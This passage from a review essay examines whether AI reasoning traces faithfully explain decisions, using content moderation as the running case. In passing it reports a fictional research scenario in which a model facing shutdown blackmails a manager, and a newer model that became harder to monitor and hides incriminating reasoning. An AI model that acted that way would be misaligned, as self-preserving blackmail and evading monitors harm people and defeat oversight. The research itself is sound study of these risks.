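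### Is an unmentioned hint a fault?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that traces are useful for communication and monitoring, but that nobody should treat a trace as a sufficient explanation without further checks. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the case against traces depends too heavily on hint tests. Any explanation in words has to leave out most of a model's computation, so a missing hint may only mean that the explanation is incomplete. They point out that the same traces often pass two other faithfulness tests, one that replaces the trace with dots and one that makes the model unlearn single reasoning steps.

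To support this, the researchers sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one in a set of several would mention the hint. When the hint came from a professor, the chance approached 90% with 16 responses from a small Gemma model, but stayed below 50% for two other small models. When the hint was in metadata or formatting, sampling more responses hardly raised the chance for any of the three.

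The 90% figure is weaker support than it seems. If each response had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶). But a moderator reads only one explanation, and at that rate she would see no mention of the hint 87% of the time. The mention rates are also unreliable. When Zaman and Srivastava checked their automatic judge against human labels, it had found only 31% of the real mentions, and 64% of the mentions it reported were false.

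An omission doesn't prove the rest of an explanation false. This matters to a researcher who wants to know whether traces contain any real reasoning, but it matters less to a moderator, because a true but incomplete explanation can lead her to the same wrong decision as a false one.

Another defence of traces is that the failures came from questions that were too easy. According to Bürger and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that a model that can answer without a trace may write one afterwards as a justification, but that a trace is a reliable guide when the model needs it to reach the answer. Even if this is correct, many moderation decisions are easy for a model, so it gives moderators little reason to trust the traces for those decisions.

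Bürger and colleagues tested the argument using only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace. The traces still failed to acknowledge sex and the thyroxine entry. The researchers also took traces written without each fact and added the fact only after the model had settled on an answer. Adding sex this late had 7% of its usual effect, and adding the thyroxine entry had 14%. Most of the facts' influence therefore seems to have passed through the written reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't present them as reasons.

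Some researchers suspect that a model's reasoning trace will reveal an influence if the model needs many consecutive steps to work out its effect. That would help with complicated asylum claims, but they haven't yet tested it.

### Do planted hints resemble ordinary cases?

Case files rarely contain hints like those used in tests, such as a professor's guess at the answer, so a model could do well on hint tests and still explain its real decisions poorly. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 points on planted hints but only two points on ordinary test questions. Training a model to mention hints could therefore give it an excellent score while barely improving its everyday explanations.

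Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Most facts in a case file are there to help, so the figure for helpful hints could be the more relevant one.

Mayne and colleagues add that hint tests become uninformative as models improve, because researchers have no switched answers to score when a model ignores every hint. Young's open-weight models still followed the hints in 20% to 45% of runs on average, but the problem may apply to the strongest commercial models.

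The best way to answer these objections is to test ordinary cases directly. Karvonen and colleagues built software that searches real conversations for surprising behaviour and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the software replaced the misleading names "max" and "min" with "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts. Each investigation costs one or two dollars, so a moderation company could afford to run several hundred on its own posts.

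Most of those investigations used models without traces. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the software on reasoning models, they also found traces that left out the cause of a decision, so the problem also occurs without planted hints. The excerpts from ordinary conversations don't show how often this happens in general, though, because the software is designed to look for unexpected behaviour.

### What can a monitor detect?

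A trace that never states a cause may still contain enough clues for a careful reader to work it out. Researchers measure this as monitorability, using a person or, more often, a second model as the monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes three kinds of test, which differ in what the monitor has to detect. For the Mill Lane post, they could ask:

- whether the three user reports changed the recommendation (an intervention test)
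- whether the model considered an innocent meaning of "visit" (a process test)
- whether the recommendation has a particular property, such as breaking the company's own policy (an outcome test).

For intervention tests, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses the same capped score as Bürger and colleagues, but counts how often the monitor attributes the result to the change. It gives the monitor the trace alone, the model's actions alone, or all the messages. If the monitor does equally well with the actions alone, it gains nothing from the trace.

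Monitorability can fall as models become more capable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its trace. The model's system card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

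OpenAI bases its warning largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and these tests don't show how well Astra would explain a moderation decision. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But a company that switches to a newer model should repeat its own tests instead of assuming that better answers come with more complete explanations.

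### From the trace to the moderator

Most of these experiments examine traces, but the moderator reads a summary, which can omit the deciding factor even when the trace includes it. Suppose the company tests 100 cases. In 40, the trace never names the deciding factor, so comparing the summary with the trace wouldn't reveal the omission. In another 12, the trace names the factor but the summary drops it, which the same comparison could catch. The moderator sees the deciding factor in the remaining 48 cases.

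## Does the written reasoning produce the model's answer?

The Mill Lane trace ends with a recommendation to remove the post, but the model might have recommended removal without writing any of the reasoning. Researchers can test this without changing the post, either by editing the trace to see whether the answer changes or by reading the model's internal activity as it writes. The written steps often affect the answer on hard problems, but on easy ones the model's answer is often fixed before it starts writing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 on exam questions that mostly test recall. For 41% of its traces, they could predict its final answer with at least 90% confidence at every step.

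### Four ways to edit a trace

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed four ways to edit a model's written reasoning to test whether its answer depends on that reasoning. The model tested is now old, and its reasoning averaged only four sentences, but researchers still use versions of these tests.

| Edit | What the researchers measure | If the result stays the same | If it changes |
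|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short and ask for an answer | How often the answer matches the one after the full trace | The missing text didn't affect the answer | The missing text did affect it |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | How often the answer matches the original | The model ignored the step or quietly corrected it | The model relied on the step |
| Reword the opening steps | Accuracy | The meaning matters, not the exact words | The wording may carry information that readers can't see |
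| Replace the trace with dots | Accuracy compared with no trace | Extra computation alone doesn't help | If accuracy rises, the model may be doing useful work that the text doesn't show |

The effect of cutting the trace short depended heavily on the task. The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

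In one of the algebra problems, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of all people own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and then chose 4.67%, so it had clearly used the faulty step. An unchanged answer would have been harder to interpret, partly because up to a fifth of the inserted "mistakes" may not have been plausible mistakes.

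Rewording the reasoning barely affected accuracy. This is encouraging for summaries, because a summary in other words would lose any information the model stored in its exact wording. Replacing the reasoning with dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of a trace seems to come from its content and not just from the additional forward passes.

A trace can explain the answer accurately without affecting it, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledge. A model might detect a threat in a single forward pass and then correctly write that the post is a threat. But the moderator would have less reason to trust the explanation, because the model would have reached the same verdict whatever it wrote.

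### When does the verdict become fixed?

Suppose a moderation company collects 100 reasoning traces about obvious spam and 100 about possible threats whose meaning depends on the rest of the thread. It cuts each trace off at 10%, 20% and so on of its length, asks the model at each point whether to remove the post or leave it up, and compares the answer with the one the model gives after the full trace.

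| Share of trace kept | Same verdict, spam | Same verdict, threats |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92 | 50 |
| 10% | 93 | 51 |
| 20% | 94 | 53 |
| 30% | 95 | 56 |
| 40% | 95 | 60 |
| 50% | 96 | 68 |
| 60% | 97 | 78 |
| 70% | 98 | 88 |
| 80% | 99 | 94 |
| 90% | 100 | 98 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

On a graph, the spam line would be almost flat and close to the top. The line for threats would start halfway up, rise slowly until 40% of the trace, climb steeply until 70%, and then level off.

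The average gap below 100 across the ten cuts from 0% to 90% is 4.1 points for spam and 30.4 for threats. Lanham and colleagues calculated a similar score, which ranged from 2 points for easy science questions to 44 for algebra.

For spam, the model reaches the same verdict without writing any reasoning as it does with it in 92 of 100 cases, so its written reasons mostly justify a verdict it would have reached anyway. For threats, the verdicts match in only 50 of 100 cases, which is what guessing would give if both verdicts were equally common. The company should therefore read the part of the model's reasoning between 40% and 70% of the way through, and check that the summaries include what it says there.

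Some early matches will be luck, especially when only two verdicts are possible. To find when a verdict becomes fixed, the company should look for the earliest cut that gives the same verdict as every later cut.

The company can't cut short a hosted model's hidden trace, but if the provider lets it switch off written reasoning, it can compare verdicts with and without a trace. Lanham and colleagues found that this comparison predicted well the results of their tests that cut the reasoning short or added mistakes to it.

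### Measuring a single step

Cutting a reasoning trace short can hide the importance of early steps. A model might write a plan in its third sentence and carry it out in its fortieth. If researchers stop the model after the third sentence, it may be unable to answer, and the plan will seem to have contributed nothing.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid this by letting the model finish:

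1. Take the trace up to the sentence being tested.
2. Let the model continue 100 times with that sentence in place and 100 times without it.
3. Among the continuations without it, ignore those that begin with a sentence of much the same meaning.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

Researchers tested 20 reasoning traces from a 14-billion-parameter model on ten difficult mathematics problems. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt affected the answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. When they instead forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence, calculations seemed to matter most.

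One problem shows why a plan can matter more than the arithmetic that follows it. The model had to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It planned to count four binary digits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The multiplication is correct, but the plan is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits. Someone who checked only the arithmetic would miss the error.

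Deleting a step once may not be enough to test its effect, because the model can write the same idea again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled the reasoning until the idea stopped coming back. In their fictional scenario, a model learns that a manager plans to shut it down and finds compromising emails about him. Sentences about the model's own survival were easy to remove and had almost no effect on whether it blackmailed him, while sentences stating plans had more. A summary that gave self-preservation as the reason would match the trace, but this test provided no evidence that the stated motive made much difference.

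Macar and colleagues also found that sentences written by hand, or copied from other traces, changed the model's decisions much less than sentences it generated itself at that point. Models often ignored the inserted text or wrote over it. Tests that insert a mistake may therefore underestimate how much a model relies on its own reasoning.

Removing a fact from the trace may not remove it from the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore adjust the parameters so that the model becomes less likely to generate a given step, then ask the question again without a trace. For the Mill Lane post, they might try to remove the information that "rat" can mean informer. If the model then recommended leaving the post up, that information had probably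 contributed to its original verdict.

Unlearning a reasoning step has to leave the rest of the model mostly intact, or a changed answer would show only that damaging a model alters its answers. Tutek and colleagues checked this with 20 other questions from each dataset, and the models gave the same answers to about 95% or more of them. An unchanged answer is weak evidence that the model didn't use the step, because the model may have reached the answer another way or the unlearning may have failed. The share of traces for which the answer changes is therefore a lower bound on the share that the model relied on. People who looked at the steps this test identified as important didn't find them plausible as explanations.

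### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

A summariser has to decide which steps to keep, usually from the text alone. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text shows which steps affect the answer, using language models as readers instead of people.

To measure a step's effect, they had the model finish its reasoning 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it:

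Effect of a step = share reaching the original answer after the step − share before the step

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences that look equally important but had different effects on its answer. The first said that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and this had no effect. The second, which came later, said that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. It raised the share of continuations that reached the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%.

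The researchers called a step consequential if it changed the chance by more than ten percentage points. Only about 2% of steps in the main comparison's traces met this standard. The researchers asked other models to find those steps, before and after training them on measured effects.

Noise in the measurements limits how high a judge can score. The best untrained judge reached about a ninth of that limit on familiar types of problem and a sixth on a new set. Trained judges did much better, but mainly when the final answer was wrong. The next table shows how often they were right about the 0.5% of steps they rated most important.

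| Final answer | Steps that really were consequential, familiar problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60% | 55–72% |
| Right | 8–16% | 18–29% |

Du and colleagues suggest that mistakes may be easier to spot than the steps behind a correct answer. Some of the success with wrong answers may also come from easy cases, because those traces often became wrong only when the model stated its answer.

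These results make it doubtful that a summariser can identify what decided a case by picking the steps that look important. The four sentences about the Mill Lane post could be copied word for word from the trace and still leave out the step that decided the verdict. The moderator doesn't know whether the verdict is right, so she can't tell whether her case is in the easier half of the table.

But the comparison is limited because the traces came from small models solving mathematics problems, and a moderator who knows the policy might recognise important steps better than another model does. An essential step can also score zero. If the model always works out that "12" is a house number, writing this down doesn't change its chance of recommending removal, even though the verdict depends on that step. A good summary should still include it, so a company shouldn't train its summariser on these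 scores alone.

### Writing on after the answer is settled

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model is already strongly committed to an answer but keeps writing as though it were still working it out. They compared three ways of predicting the final answer from part of a trace.

The researchers trained a small program, called a probe, to predict the answer from the model's activations, the numbers it computes in each layer. A probe that looked at one token at a time did little better than chance, so they used one that could combine information from every token so far. They also stopped the model partway through its reasoning and forced it to answer. Finally, they gave the same part of the trace to Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify which answer, if any, the text had reached. If the probe can predict the answer long before Gemini can identify it from the text, the trace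 omits information that the activations already contain.

The four-option questions came from a corrected version of MMLU, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table shows how much the probe and the text reader differed in how their accuracy changed as the trace went on. A score near zero means that both improved at about the same rate.

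| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On one recall question about the term "New World Order", the probe predicted the final answer with over 90% confidence before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe first predicted a wrong answer, then switched when the model wrote about a difference between two versions of the language.

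The researchers also used the probe to stop DeepSeek-R1 early on MMLU, which saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the model's accuracy when they stopped it as soon as the probe was 95% confident.

The danger for the moderator is that the summary may describe deliberation that had no effect on the verdict. If she reads that the model considered and rejected an innocent meaning of "visit", she may feel less need to consider that meaning herself.

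Written doubts are still some evidence that the model is unsure. DeepSeek-R1 changed direction, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered something in about one step in 50 in traces where the probe was confident throughout, and in about one in 22 in other traces. Boppana and colleagues write in their abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" alongside large internal shifts, which is too strong for a twofold difference. The difference is nevertheless a reason for a summariser to keep the doubts.

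In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in nine models on seven sets of questions. At each step they estimated how much probability the model's activations gave to the correct answer, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the model kept writing while its internal answer hardly changed.

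The 61.9% doesn't mean that the other 38% of the reasoning is false. Li and colleagues count a model as committed once the correct answer has a probability of 30%, which is barely above chance with four options, although other thresholds gave similar results. A trace that gives its reasons first and its answer last, as people are taught to do, would also score lower. Better evidence comes from replacing the text of the apparently idle steps, which lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, while replacing other steps lowered it more.

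### Are traces more informative in hard cases?

A model that can't answer a question without written steps has to use them, so a reader should learn more from its trace about how it reached its answer. Nwadike and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for this, and much of the experimental evidence supports it. Lanham and colleagues found that traces changed the answer to an addition problem more often when there were more numbers to add. Du and colleagues found at least one consequential step in nearly all the traces they studied on the hardest competition problems, and fewer such steps in traces on easier sets.

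This is encouraging for moderators and caseworkers, who need explanations most in hard cases. But how hard a case is depends on the model. Lanham and colleagues found that, on seven of eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter one did. Boppana and colleagues could also predict larger models' answers earlier in the trace than smaller models'. A company that switches to a more capable model may therefore get better verdicts that depend less on the written reasoning.

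A cue in the prompt can also make a hard case easy for the model. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 accounts of personal conflicts and asked it whether the writer was in the wrong. Without a cue, 58% of its traces contained a consequential step. When the prompt suggested that the writer wasn't in the wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time, and only 15% of its traces contained a consequential step. This is another reason to keep the first verdict out of the file when a model reviews an appeal.

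The strongest objection to relying on difficulty comes from a medical experiment by Bürger and colleagues. Traces failed to give a patient's sex as a reason even when the model couldn't reach the diagnosis without a trace. Li and colleagues provide weaker evidence that, across 35 combinations of models and question sets, the text and the internal answer tended to agree less where traces improved accuracy more (correlation −0.42). A single planning task accounts for much of this result, and the rank correlation isn't significant. The measure of agreement also depends on timing, so a trace could score badly for stating its answer late even if every step helped produce it.

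On harder questions, the trace is therefore more likely to affect the answer, but it may still leave out something that mattered. DeepSeek-R1 showed almost no performative reasoning on the hard science questions, while gpt-oss-120b still showed about half as much as on the easy ones. A company would need to measure this for its own model and cases.

### Why one test isn't enough

A trace can produce the answer and still omit the reason for it. Macar and colleagues showed this by taking traces in which a model had followed a planted hint without mentioning it, and copying the opening sentences into a prompt that contained no hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The hint's influence built up gradually, through small choices about which facts to recall and when to stop checking. The word "Wait", which often marks a second thought, appeared 30%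 less frequently when the model had seen a hint.

They found something similar when a small model decided whether to interview candidates for a computing job. The CVs were identical except for the names, which suggested each candidate's sex and ethnicity. Differences in which sentences appeared in the traces accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between Black women and white men, although the effect was statistically significant for only five of eight CVs. Sentences that called a candidate overqualified pushed the model towards rejection. A recruiter who reads "overqualified" in one trace can't tell whether the model would have written it about the same candidate with a different name.

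An editing test would rightly find that these sentences affect the decision. Only a comparison between names would reveal the bias.

Tests can also disagree about the same trace. Zaman and Srivastava took traces that had failed a planted-hint test and replaced them with dots, counting a trace as passing if the answer changed. More than 20% passed in many settings, and up to 60% did for one small Llama model. When they applied the unlearning test to that model, at least half of the traces they could evaluate passed. A small Gemma model did relatively well with dots but badly with unlearning. Replacing the trace with dots tests whether the model uses the written text, while unlearning tests whether the same knowledge in its parameters affects the answer.

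Probes have a different weakness. They can find information about the answer in a model's activations even if the model isn't using it. Li and colleagues tested whether the model was using it by removing the part of the activations that pointed to the answer. The largest effect was a change in whether the model was right in 55% of cases, but that figure comes from 20 questions and the strongest of several settings.

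Nobody has an independent record of a model's real reasoning to compare these results with, so it is unclear how much weight each test deserves, as Lanham and colleagues point out. They treat each test as ruling out a particular kind of failure, and a company can sensibly do the same. If verdicts rarely change when the trace is removed, the company should treat the reasons as justification. Even if verdicts do change, it still needs to alter facts in the case file to see what the reasons leave out.

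### Making the steps matter

Training a model to reason at length doesn't reliably make its answer depend on the text. Li and colleagues compared ordinary Qwen2.5 models with versions trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. Agreement between the text and the internal answer rose by 5.6 points for the 14-billion-parameter model, hardly changed for the 7-billion one, and fell by 10.6 points for the 32-billion one. Without one question set, the fall shrinks to 1.2 points. The training also changed the type of mismatch in the largest model. The trained version wrote fewer idle steps, but its text conflicted with its internal answer more often.

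Training models directly for faithfulness seems more promising. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 method called counterfactual simulation training, which improved faithfulness in controlled settings. There is little evidence yet that this carries over to everyday decisions.

Developers can also design a system so that its answer depends on the written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues describe a method in which a model writes a short program and a computer runs it to get the answer, so the program can't be a justification added afterwards. They also cite work in which splitting a question into smaller ones made answers depend more on the written steps, as measured by tests that cut the steps short or add mistakes to them.

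A moderation company could combine these ideas by having the model answer separate questions about the Mill Lane post, such as whether readers can identify the man and whether the post urges people to confront him. A fixed program would then apply the policy to the answers. The moderator would see the exact inputs to the verdict and could check each one against the thread.

The model could still answer "yes" to a question because it was already inclined to remove the post. To reduce that risk, the company could ask each question in a separate run, without mentioning the verdict or the other answers. Each run would then have less context, which might matter for a post like this one, where "rat", "12" and "visit" make sense only together.

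## Which ways of presenting reasons help reviewers catch errors?

Lim and colleagues tested how well people find a planted mistake in a model's reasoning, and plain step-by-step text worked better than five other formats. Other researchers have linked the reasons to evidence one click away, made people decide before they see the AI's advice, or trained a model on people's past decisions. Each approach has shown some benefit, but few of the experiments report how long people took, and some designs that help people catch more errors also slow them down or annoy them.

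### Plain steps or a plan?

Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve short arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. Each of the 50 participants then checked one problem for errors in all six formats, shown in random order. The researchers had planted a single mistake, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the versions. Participants had to pick the faulty step or report that there was none. Reporting an error in a correct version counted as a false alarm.

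| Format | What the reader sees | Faulty step found | False alarms | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | The reasoning in order | 95.5% | 7.7% | 11 people |
| Sub-questions | Smaller questions, answered in turn | 90.5% | 20.8% | 11 |
| Majority vote | One of five attempts, with how many agreed | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0 |
| Direct answer | An answer given without a request for reasoning | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3 |
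| Plan first | A plan, then the steps that carry it out | 57.1% | 19.2% | 13 |
| Template | A general method, then its use on this problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 7 |

Most of these percentages seem to rest on about 25 judgements each. The 95.5% for plain steps would fit 21 of 22 faulty steps found, and the 57.1% for the plan would fit 12 of 21. That difference is probably too large to be due to chance. The false-alarm rates for the same two formats would fit 2 and 5 responses out of 26, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

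If the rates held for 1,000 traces, 100 of them with an error, reviewers would find 96 of the errors with plain steps and 57 with the plan. They would also raise 69 false alarms with plain steps and 173 with the plan. At five minutes per false alarm, they would waste about six hours with plain steps and 14 with the plan.

Lim and colleagues suggest that added structure can hide errors or misdirect attention. Including a plan also did little to make the structure of the reasoning clearer. In a separate task, people identified a change of approach in 60% of traces with a plan and 58% of those with plain steps.

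The paper criticizes the sub-question format too harshly. It contrasts the format's false-alarm rate, the highest of the six, with participants' belief that it was the best for locating errors. But people located 90.5% of the errors with it, so that belief was nearly right. The figures for sub-questions and templates also include factual problems, where the researchers planted no errors for the other formats. This difference doesn't affect the comparison between plain steps and the plan.

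The moderator shouldn't expect to catch 95.5% of errors. The traces averaged about four steps, and participants saw other versions of the same problem, so they could notice when one disagreed with the rest. Lim and colleagues' software logged how long people took, but the paper reports no times. Still, plain steps are easy to produce, so a company has little reason to use a more elaborate format until a larger study shows a benefit.

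### Dividing a long trace into chapters

A trace of several thousand words is hard to check in any format. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested software that turns such a trace into an outline. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorts the steps of a DeepSeek-R1 trace into up to four phases and writes a short summary of each: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it, and settling on an answer. Readers see the phases as large blocks or along a timeline, and can click through the summaries to the original text.

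Eighteen people tried the blocks, the timeline and the raw trace, using a different problem for each format. They described the model's strategy better with either visual layout, scoring a median of 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1 for the raw trace. They also found the visual layouts less demanding, and all but one preferred a visual layout to the raw trace.

The software didn't help reviewers judge whether the answer was right. They were correct in 17 of 18 cases with the raw trace, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were too easy to reveal a benefit. One, for example, only asked for the sum of 48 and half of 48. Differences in time weren't significant, perhaps because clicking through the layouts took up the time people saved on reading.

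When people estimated how much of the reasoning the model had spent checking its work, the median error was 14.6 percentage points with the raw trace and 0.3 with the visual layouts. This is the most striking result but also the least informative because, as Felder and colleagues acknowledge, the layouts displayed that share on the screen.

Even so, the link from each summary to the original text is valuable. The asylum caseworkers in the Home Office pilot had no such links. The Mill Lane moderator could use one to find the word "borderline", but only if she clicked on it and her company had access to the trace.

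### Do people open the evidence?

People seldom follow links to outside sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual questions. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people accepted it in nine of them. Across the whole study, people answered correctly despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT 11 times, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases. In another four cases, they checked sources but still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer.

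Kim and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with a fictional AI that was right half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links. Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. People agreed with wrong answers less often when the answers came with links, or when the explanation contradicted itself.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants opened a link only 22% to 28% of the time, and suggests that the links helped mainly by looking credible. That could explain why links made people more confident, but not how they helped people catch errors, since a credible link beside a wrong answer should make the answer more convincing. It seems more likely that the minority who opened the links found the mistakes.

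*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues. The experiment showed 208 participants an AI's verdict on each of eight claims, with two documents of evidence on the same screen. Most participants opened both documents for every claim. For each claim, participants chose either to use the verdict or to "do more research". This resembles the moderator's choice between accepting and escalating, except that nobody had to do the research.

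| What people saw with the verdict | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Gap (points) | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 | 83% |
| Certainty and reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 | 57% |
| Certainty and reasons for that level of certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 | 55% |

People given written reasons checked less of the evidence but were about as good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they used the verdicts. For the last group, the AI pointed out where the evidence agreed or conflicted. That group used the fewest wrong verdicts, but some members found the explanations confusing.

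Every group could open the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence helped. In early trials with no time limit, people often read the evidence and ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues then added a limit of five minutes per claim and asked people whether to use the AI's verdict instead of whether the claim was true. These changes made the experiment a better test of AI advice, but the early trials suggest that people with good evidence and enough time may not need it.

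Checking evidence takes time. Participants needed about 30 minutes for eight claims, a practice example and a questionnaire, so they may have spent two or three minutes on each claim, while the Snapchat moderators spent 18 seconds on a post. A moderation company would therefore have to keep the evidence very short, for example by showing comment 14 below the sentence about the house number. Like the Snapchat tags, that would be quick to verify, which Fok and Weld think makes an explanation useful.

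The evidence should also come with its source. When Warren and colleagues removed the source names, some participants treated passages with statistics as more credible, although they couldn't tell who had produced the numbers.

A summariser should keep the contradictions in a model's output, because they can alert reviewers to errors. Showing them takes no extra work, since the model has already written them. In the first study by Kim and colleagues, ChatGPT dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed, asked three more questions and reached the right answer. A summary that gave only one date would have removed that warning. Reviewers should treat a contradiction as a reason to check again rather than as proof of a wrong verdict, since a right verdict can also come with muddled reasons.

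### Deciding before seeing the advice

A reviewer who has already reached a verdict can't simply adopt the model's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea before today's chatbots existed. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave its reasons. The researchers compared the usual display, with everything visible at once, with three designs meant to make people think:

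- People chose first, then saw the suggestion and could change their choice.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Together, these designs significantly reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, but didn't eliminate the problem. People gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, so some moderators might gain little from them.

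A later experiment, reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), was less encouraging. In it, 400 people attempted law-school logic questions or estimated quantities from images. Everyone answered first, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. The researchers added a disclaimer to the advice, highlighted uncertain parts or left the answer implicit. These changes made people less likely to follow wrong advice but generally didn't improve their judgement of when to follow it. In some settings, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice. Because everyone answered first, the experiment doesn't show how answering first affected the results.

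More scepticism can also reduce accuracy if people reject too many right answers. If a model is right 90% of the time, rejecting about 1.7 percentage points more of its right answers cancels the benefit of rejecting 15 points more of its wrong ones.

How much a delay matters depends on how long each case takes to review. A 30-second wait would hardly matter to a caseworker who spends 49 minutes on a transcript. For the Snapchat moderators, it would raise the time per post from 18 seconds to 48 and cut a seven-hour day's output from about 1,390 posts to 520, unless they used the wait to read the post.

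Deciding before reading the AI's reasons suits the moderator better than the caseworker. The moderator has to read the post anyway, so she would only need to record a verdict before reading the four sentences. The caseworker would have to read the whole transcript first, and reading the summary afterwards would add to her time. Her employer probably can't have both an independent first verdict and the time saving. As a compromise, it could ask for a first verdict only in risky cases, such as those where repeated runs of the model disagree.

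### Training explanations on people's decisions

Instead of choosing a format by hand, Shu and colleagues trained a model to write explanations that lead people to correct decisions. They call the method HD-RL, and they tested it on the task of telling whether a person or an AI wrote a short text. It has five steps:

1. The researchers collected 2,260 Reddit posts written before ChatGPT's release and had GPT-5.4 write a new version of each from a summary. They therefore knew which texts were AI-written.
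2. Three leading models wrote hints about 2,712 of the texts. Each hint began with "Look for", and none stated a verdict.
3. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers read texts with hints and made 21,263 decisions.
4. The researchers used these decisions to train a predictor that estimates how likely people are to call a text AI-written when they see a given hint.
5. They trained another model, Qwen 3.6, to write new hints. It wrote eight sets of hints for each text, the predictor scored them, and the training made high-scoring hints more likely.

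For a text *x* whose true author type is *y*, the model writes hints *e* and a reader makes a decision *a*. The training should choose the model's parameters θ to maximise

*J*(θ) = E[*U*(*a*, *y*)]

Here *U* is 1 if the decision is right and 0 if it is wrong, and E is the average over texts, hints and readers. *J* is therefore the share of correct decisions. Nobody can ask people about every hint during training, so the researchers used the predictor's estimate *q* of the chance that a reader decides correctly:

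Reward = max(1 + ln *q*, −5)

During training, a hint earns a reward of 0.89 if it gives readers a 90% chance of being right, 0.31 for a 50% chance, and −1.30 for a 10% chance, so badly misleading hints are penalised heavily. Smaller penalties discourage long hints and large departures from the original model.

The predictor was right 71.0% of the time on new texts, close to the paper's stated maximum of 72.9%. The paper calculated that maximum by predicting the majority decision for each text and hint, with about four decisions on each. This method would match about 69% of decisions even if everyone had guessed at random. If people's choices were 71% predictable, it should match at least 75%, so the stated maximum seems too low. The paper may have scored the two figures differently, so they don't show that the predictor is nearly perfect.

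In the final test, 693 people made 7,455 decisions about new texts. Each person saw hints from one of four versions of Qwen 3.6, which differed in what the training rewarded. The accuracy figures are adjusted for differences between texts and between people.

| What the training rewarded | All texts | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, predicted from people's choices | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
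| Correct decisions, predicted from an AI's choices | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| The model's own correct verdicts | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| Hints that another AI preferred | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

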